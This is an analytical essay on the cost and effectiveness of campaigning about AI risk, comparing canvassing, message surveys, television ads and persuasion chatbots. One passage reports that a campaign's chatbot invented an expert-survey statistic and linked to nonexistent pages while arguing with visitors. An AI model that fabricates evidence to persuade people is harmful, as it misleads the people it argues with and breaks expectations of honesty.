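Volunteers have had more direct conversations about AI while campaigning for politicians. In 2026, Alex Bores, who was sympathetic to AI safety, ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One experienced volunteer wrote about canvassing there for about five shifts in a month, telling passers-by that people "could lose control" of AI and that companies were developing it too fast. The volunteer reported that about 90% of the voters they spoke to stayed for the full conversation, which was unusual in their experience, and that four to eight conversations an hour were persuasive.

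The volunteer counted a conversation as persuasive if they thought it had made the voter at least 15% more likely to choose Bores and the voter also took a leaflet or left contact details. Both criteria are weak measures of belief, because the first is the volunteer's guess and people can take a leaflet to end a conversation politely. Voters who stop for a campaigner on the street are also more interested in politics than those who walk past.

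The phrase about losing control is also ambiguous. The volunteer meant that AI systems might escape human control, but a voter could easily agree because they feel that companies and employers use AI without asking anyone. The volunteer did not ask voters whether they worried more about extinction than unemployment. The account suggests that voters in this district were willing to talk about AI, but it does not show that the conversations made them believe in extinction risk.

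The result of the primary could not show what effect the conversations had, regardless of who won. If each shift lasted three hours, five shifts would have produced 60 to 120 persuasive conversations. If each conversation raised the chance of a vote for Bores by 15 percentage points, that would be 9 to 18 extra votes, in a district where tens of thousands of people vote in a primary. Advertising, endorsements and news coverage reached the same voters, and some voters liked Bores for reasons unrelated to AI. To find out whether talking about AI helped, the campaign would have needed to randomly choose which voters to talk to about AI, then survey both groups later.

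Campaigners have also built a website chatbot that argues with visitors about why AI might kill everyone. Visitors can rate its answers from 0 to 10, where 10 means the chatbot completely changed their mind. Only visitors who care enough give a rating, and at least one gave it zero because they already agreed. A critic found that the chatbot had invented a statistic from a survey of experts and linked to pages that did not exist. Its makers replied that it rarely discusses surveys and that its arguments are sound.

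### Jobs and children, or extinction

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk to the public about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues think that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise people and that campaigns should focus on harms to jobs and children. Their group includes staff of the Seismic Foundation, which works on public engagement with AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. People defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them. They underestimate exponential growth, so they doubt that AI could improve as fast as some forecasts predict. They also engage more readily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, is an awkward counterexample because it drew a huge audience to an equally deadly subject. Trippenbach and colleagues respond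 that many people in 1983 had lived through the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

To test their view, they surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times with different sets. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

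This method ranks messages against each other but does not measure whether any of them changes a belief. If one message would raise a reader's concern by 8 points and another by 6, the second would lose every comparison despite working nearly as well. One message would still come first even if neither had any effect. People chose the message they thought would move them, and nobody recorded whether they later signed a petition or contacted a representative.

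Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message, in which a person says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without it, the average rose to about zero, meaning people chose the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. The score for existential risk could depend just as much on the wording of its three messages.

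The results differ when people rate goals separately. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people called human control of AI a high priority as said the same of protecting workers. The two results are compatible, because someone can consider both goals very important and still pick jobs when forced to choose. Even Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, slightly more than the 57% in their own five-country survey who were concerned about jobs.

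Participants in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw job losses as a political issue, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. A campaign about employment could therefore make such people more anxious without making them more likely to write to a legislator.

One argument for talking plainly about extinction is that people concerned about AI for other reasons may support policies that don't address that risk. Someone worried about jobs may support retraining schemes or limits on chatbots in medicine, neither of which would prevent a loss of control. Supporters of the two causes could also come into conflict, because halting AI development might cause a recession, and people who joined a campaign to protect their jobs might then oppose the halt. On this view, a campaign for rules to prevent a loss of control has to explain why they are needed.

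Jain's poll is the strongest evidence against relying on extinction alone. About 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only about 2% of all voters both thought it likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else (4% of voters out of the remaining 73%). The figures are rounded, so this small difference could disappear in the full data. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make people hardly any more likely to treat it as a leading political issue.

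This supports Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that salience is the main obstacle, though not necessarily their solution. Most of the voters who ranked AI highly did not think extinction was likely, so they already had other reasons to care about AI, perhaps including jobs. But the poll does not show that messages about jobs would persuade the remaining voters to care, or that those voters would then support measures to prevent extinction.

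A message about extinction can also be concrete. In Wilson's pilot, the highest-scoring text was a story about people gradually losing control of AI. On a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned), its readers averaged 1.88, compared with 1.52 for a text about experts' views and 1.24 for one explaining why AI might pursue goals too literally. With about 25 readers per text, these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). But a story lets readers imagine particular people and decisions, which could help them relate the danger to their own lives without replacing it with a different danger.

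## Reach, persistence and cost compared

A ten-minute conversation costs much more than showing someone an advertisement. A campaign with a fixed budget therefore has to weigh the larger or longer-lasting effect of a conversation against the number of people the campaign could reach by broadcasting.

### Person-weeks per dollar

One formula covers all of these quantities:

change per dollar = people reached × initial effect × average duration ÷ cost

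If the effect is the share of people who change their minds and the duration is in weeks, the formula gives a result in person-weeks, where one person-week is one person holding the new view for one week. Ten people who hold it for one week count the same as one person who holds it for ten. This measure suits a campaign for steady public support, but not one that needs a majority on a particular day.

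Average duration is the area under the decay curve divided by the effect at the start. For exponential decay with half-life h, it is h ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 half-lives. It is longer than the half-life because some of the effect lasts well beyond that point. A half-life of four days gives an average duration of just under six days, and a half-life of nine months gives 13 months.

### Television and the doorstep

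In the Texas experiment, researchers randomised where and when a governor's television advertisements ran. J-PAL multiplies a 5-point shift by an electorate of 14 million to get 700,000 people shifted. The heaviest advertising cost about $3 million a week, or $4.29 per person shifted. The effect was gone a week later, so it lasted about one week on average, which makes the cost per person-week roughly the same.

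In the immigration trial, the full deep canvass raised strong support for the average policy from 29% to 33%, or one extra strong supporter for every 25 people reached. The effect was still there at the last survey, more than four months later. If it lasted 17 weeks and then vanished, canvassing produced 0.04 × 17 = 0.68 person-weeks of strong support per person reached. At television's price of $4.29 per person-week, that much support would cost 0.68 × $4.29 = $2.92. Canvassing is therefore cheaper than television only if it costs less than about $3 per person reached.

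A conversation about immigration probably costs more than $3. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported figures from 2004 for short visits that encouraged people to vote, in which a canvasser paid $16 an hour contacted 12 people an hour, at $1.33 each. The immigration conversations averaged 11 minutes, which would cost $2.93 at the same wage, not counting the time spent walking between houses.

Canvassers also spend time on doors that nobody answers. In six trials of canvassing to raise turnout, they contacted 14% to 45% of their assigned households, according to J-PAL. The immigration trial reached 30%, which means a little over two failed attempts for each conversation. If each failed attempt takes two minutes, the cost per conversation rises to about $4.20. That estimate still uses 2004 wages and leaves out training, supervision and transport, which cost money even when the canvassers are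 unpaid volunteers.

Few published figures exist for the cost of deep canvassing. *Deep Canvassing Primer*, a 2016 guide by Fleischer, Keating and other practitioners and researchers, uses an illustrative figure of $10 per contact, not a measured cost. It also mentions a programme that made only 25% fewer contacts than conventional canvassing. A drop that small is impossible for a canvasser who would otherwise contact 12 people an hour, because nine ten-minute conversations take 90 minutes.

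At $10 per contact, the canvass costs about $15 per person-week, more than three times as much as television. But the answer depends heavily on a few assumptions:

| Assumption | Canvassing wins if each person reached costs less than |
|---|---|
| As above | $2.90 |
| Any support counts, not just strong support (a 2.2-point rise) | $1.60 |
| The conversation's effect has a half-life of nine months | $9.70 |
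| Only one advertisement in four works | $11.70 |
| The advertisements have no effect | Any price |

The last two rows are realistic, because three of the four issue advertisements in *“Outside Lobbying” over the Airwaves* had minimal influence on opinion. That trial may also be a fairer comparison than the Texas one, since its advertisements covered the same issues as the deep canvasses.

The two figures also measure different outcomes, since the Texas figure is about preference for one candidate and the canvassing figure is an average across five policies. A four-point rise in that average could mean that 4% of people came to strongly support all five policies, or that 20% came to strongly support one more. A person-week of liking a governor more may not have the same value as a person-week of stronger support for a policy.

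### When only one day counts

If a legislature voted on a bill eight weeks after a campaign ended, the Texas advertisements would have no effect left, so the money spent on them would be wasted. The canvass would still have its four extra strong supporters per hundred people reached, at $250 per extra supporter if each contact costs $10.

If the campaign knows the date, it can run the advertisements in the last week and pay $4.29 per person, provided they still work then. They may not in a partisan election, since canvassing in Ohio's Senate race worked in late summer but not in the autumn. A campaign about AI risk may not know the date, because bills and regulatory decisions can come at short notice. It would have to advertise continuously or use a method whose effects last.

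The number of voters also limits how many people canvassers can persuade. To match the 700,000 people television shifted, canvassers would need 17.5 million conversations, but Texas had only 14 million voters.

### Chatbots and the price of attention

Campaigns that use a chatbot don't have to pay a canvasser. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with a conventional video advertisement. In their framework, people must first receive a message and then accept it to be persuaded.

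One experiment measured acceptance by comparing a chatbot with a three-minute video in which a teacher described students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. Both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by about 13 points immediately and 5 points five weeks later. On an index of three questions, the chatbot kept 57% of its initial effect and the video 56%. This is one of the few direct comparisons of how long the effects of dialogue and a static message last, and dialogue had no advantage. But the researchers chose the video because it had worked well before, and participants had to watch it.

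The researchers recruited people in three ways to measure the cost of getting them to take part. The cost per person persuaded is the cost of each conversation divided by the 5-point lasting effect.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with an offer of $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |

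The $100 figure for video is deliberately pessimistic. Chen and colleagues assumed a high price of 5 cents per viewing, and that an advertisement people had not agreed to watch would have 1% of the effect it had in the experiment, the lowest guess among 12 experts they surveyed. At the median guess, 14%, the cost falls to about $7. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect, although people who came through Meta engaged less with it than paid survey participants did. The video is cheaper than the cheapest chatbot if it keeps more than about 2% of its experimental effect.

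In the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, newer models raised support for the same policy by 20 points instead of 13. If the effect fades at the same rate, the cost per person persuaded falls to between $31 and $48.

But making a model more persuasive does not make people want to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, only 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and, even on the pessimistic assumption, persuade 21,000. Putting persuasion into a chatbot that people already use doesn't fully solve the problem, since many participants in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* never saw the message.

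### The long tail

Follow-ups after a few weeks can give a wrong estimate of how long an effect lasts on average. In the 2025 study of British political issues, about 39% of a chatbot's effect remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that roughly a third of the effect on voters remained after a month. If the decline were exponential, the British figure would imply that the effect lasts about a month on average and almost disappears within a year.

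Some of the effect lasts longer than that. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, argue with people about British policies in text chats. After a median of ten months, they questioned 2,782 of the participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. Only the AI's remaining effect was statistically significant.

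If an effect starts at 100%, falls in a straight line to 39% after a month and then to 14% after ten months, its average duration over that period is about three months. This somewhat overstates the duration because real effects fall fastest at first. The figures also come from two studies with different models. Even so, calculating the duration from a one-month follow-up could undervalue the conversation by a factor of two or more. The same could be true of advertisements, since the Texas trial was too small to detect a remaining effect of less than a point.

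The result also suggests that the effects of human conversation may not last. The professional canvassers and debaters had almost no remaining effect after ten months, though they were typing to strangers rather than exchanging stories on a doorstep. Nobody has followed the people in the immigration canvass for that long.

### Moving national opinion by one point

The United States has about 260 million adults, so a one-point shift means changing the minds of 2.6 million people. If canvassers gain four strong supporters for every hundred people reached, as in the immigration trial, they would need 65 million conversations. This assumes that new canvassers do as well as those in the trial, that nobody has two conversations, that the effect does not fade before the campaign ends, and that the people they persuade do not persuade anyone else.

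At $10 each, 65 million conversations would cost $650 million. At 16 minutes each, including unanswered doors, they would take about 17 million hours, which is a year's work for 17,000 people canvassing 20 hours a week. Existing groups are far smaller. Changing the Conversation Together's *Evaluating Impact 2020* (2021) reports 14,787 conversations by 834 volunteers in 15 months, or about 18 per volunteer. At that rate, holding 65 million conversations in 15 months would take 3.7 million volunteers.

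Even if a campaign could afford to send canvassers to every adult in the country, one round of visits would change overall opinion only slightly. If canvassers reached 30% of adults and shifted their views by an average of 4 points, the overall shift would be 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 points.

Phoning people instead of visiting them does not help much. In Michigan in 2020, People's Action and its local member group made 1.2 million calls and had 32,000 deep canvass conversations, about one for every 38 calls. Since phone conversations have about half the effect of visits, a one-point shift would take 130 million phone conversations, which at that rate would require nearly five billion calls.

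Producing the same shift with a chatbot would take 52 million conversations if each had the 5-point lasting effect that Chen and colleagues measured. At their prices, that would cost only $124 million to $191 million. But even if every American adult saw the offer on Meta and responded at the same rate, only 2.3 million conversations would take place, which would move national opinion by 0.04 points.

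Keeping opinion one point higher for a year would cost about $580 million on television, if the Texas advertisements kept working every week. Canvassing would cost about $600 million if its effect had a half-life of nine months, because canvassers would need about five million new conversations a month to replace the effects that faded. Each figure uses the more favourable assumptions for its channel.

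Opinions on AI risk are weaker than opinions on immigration, so conversations might change more of them. If ten conversations in a hundred changed someone's mind, instead of four, the campaign would still need 26 million conversations. A single congressional district is a more practical target. In an average district, a one-point shift would take about 150,000 conversations at the immigration rate, or 60,000 at the higher rate.

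Choosing whom to talk to could also help. Kalla and Broockman, in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters about Candidates*, describe campaigns that ran early experiments to find persuadable voters, then concentrated on similar people. This gained 5.6 more votes per hundred conversations than ordinary targeting in one state's presidential race, and 9.3 more in another state's Senate race. A campaign about AI could do the same, but it would first have to pay for the experiment, and it would eventually run out of people who are easy to persuade.

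### Using broadcasting and conversation together

A campaign could use mass media to get people's attention, then persuade them through conversation. For example, it could run an advertisement explaining that some AI researchers fear a loss of human control, then send canvassers to answer questions about why. Television viewers can remember a fact from an advertisement without changing their opinion, so a conversation about what the fact means might persuade them more than another advertisement would.

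Suppose everyone on a canvassing list sees an advertisement five times at 5 cents a viewing. That adds 25 cents per name, or 83 cents per person reached if canvassers reach 30% of the list. If a conversation costs $10, the advertisements pay for themselves if they make conversations 8.3% more effective, producing 4.33 extra supporters per hundred conversations instead of 4. They could also pay for themselves by making more people willing to talk, or by reminding people afterward so that the effect lasts about ten days longer.

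Adding conversations to an advertising campaign is harder to justify. If the advertisements work as they did in Texas, a $10 conversation would have to be more than three times as valuable as it was in the immigration trial to be worth the money. The combination is therefore most likely to beat either channel alone when advertisements attract attention but do not persuade, and when people who have seen them are much more receptive to a conversation.

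Combining advertisements with canvassing could also do worse than expected. The advertisements may persuade people whom canvassers would have persuaded anyway, or provoke opponents into running their own. In Odisha, people had fewer conversations when everyone was publicly told that every household had the same information.

To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to advertisements, a conversation, both or neither, then ask all four groups the same questions for at least a year. Detecting the 0.33-point gain that would cover the cost of the advertisements would require surveying roughly 600,000 people, which is unrealistic. Detecting a doubling of the conversation's effect, from 4 points to 8, would require only about 4,300 people in the two groups that have conversations. They would also need to record the cost of each contact, including training and failed attempts,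 and ask participants whether they had told anyone else, because a conversation that leads to others would be worth more than one would estimate from these prices.
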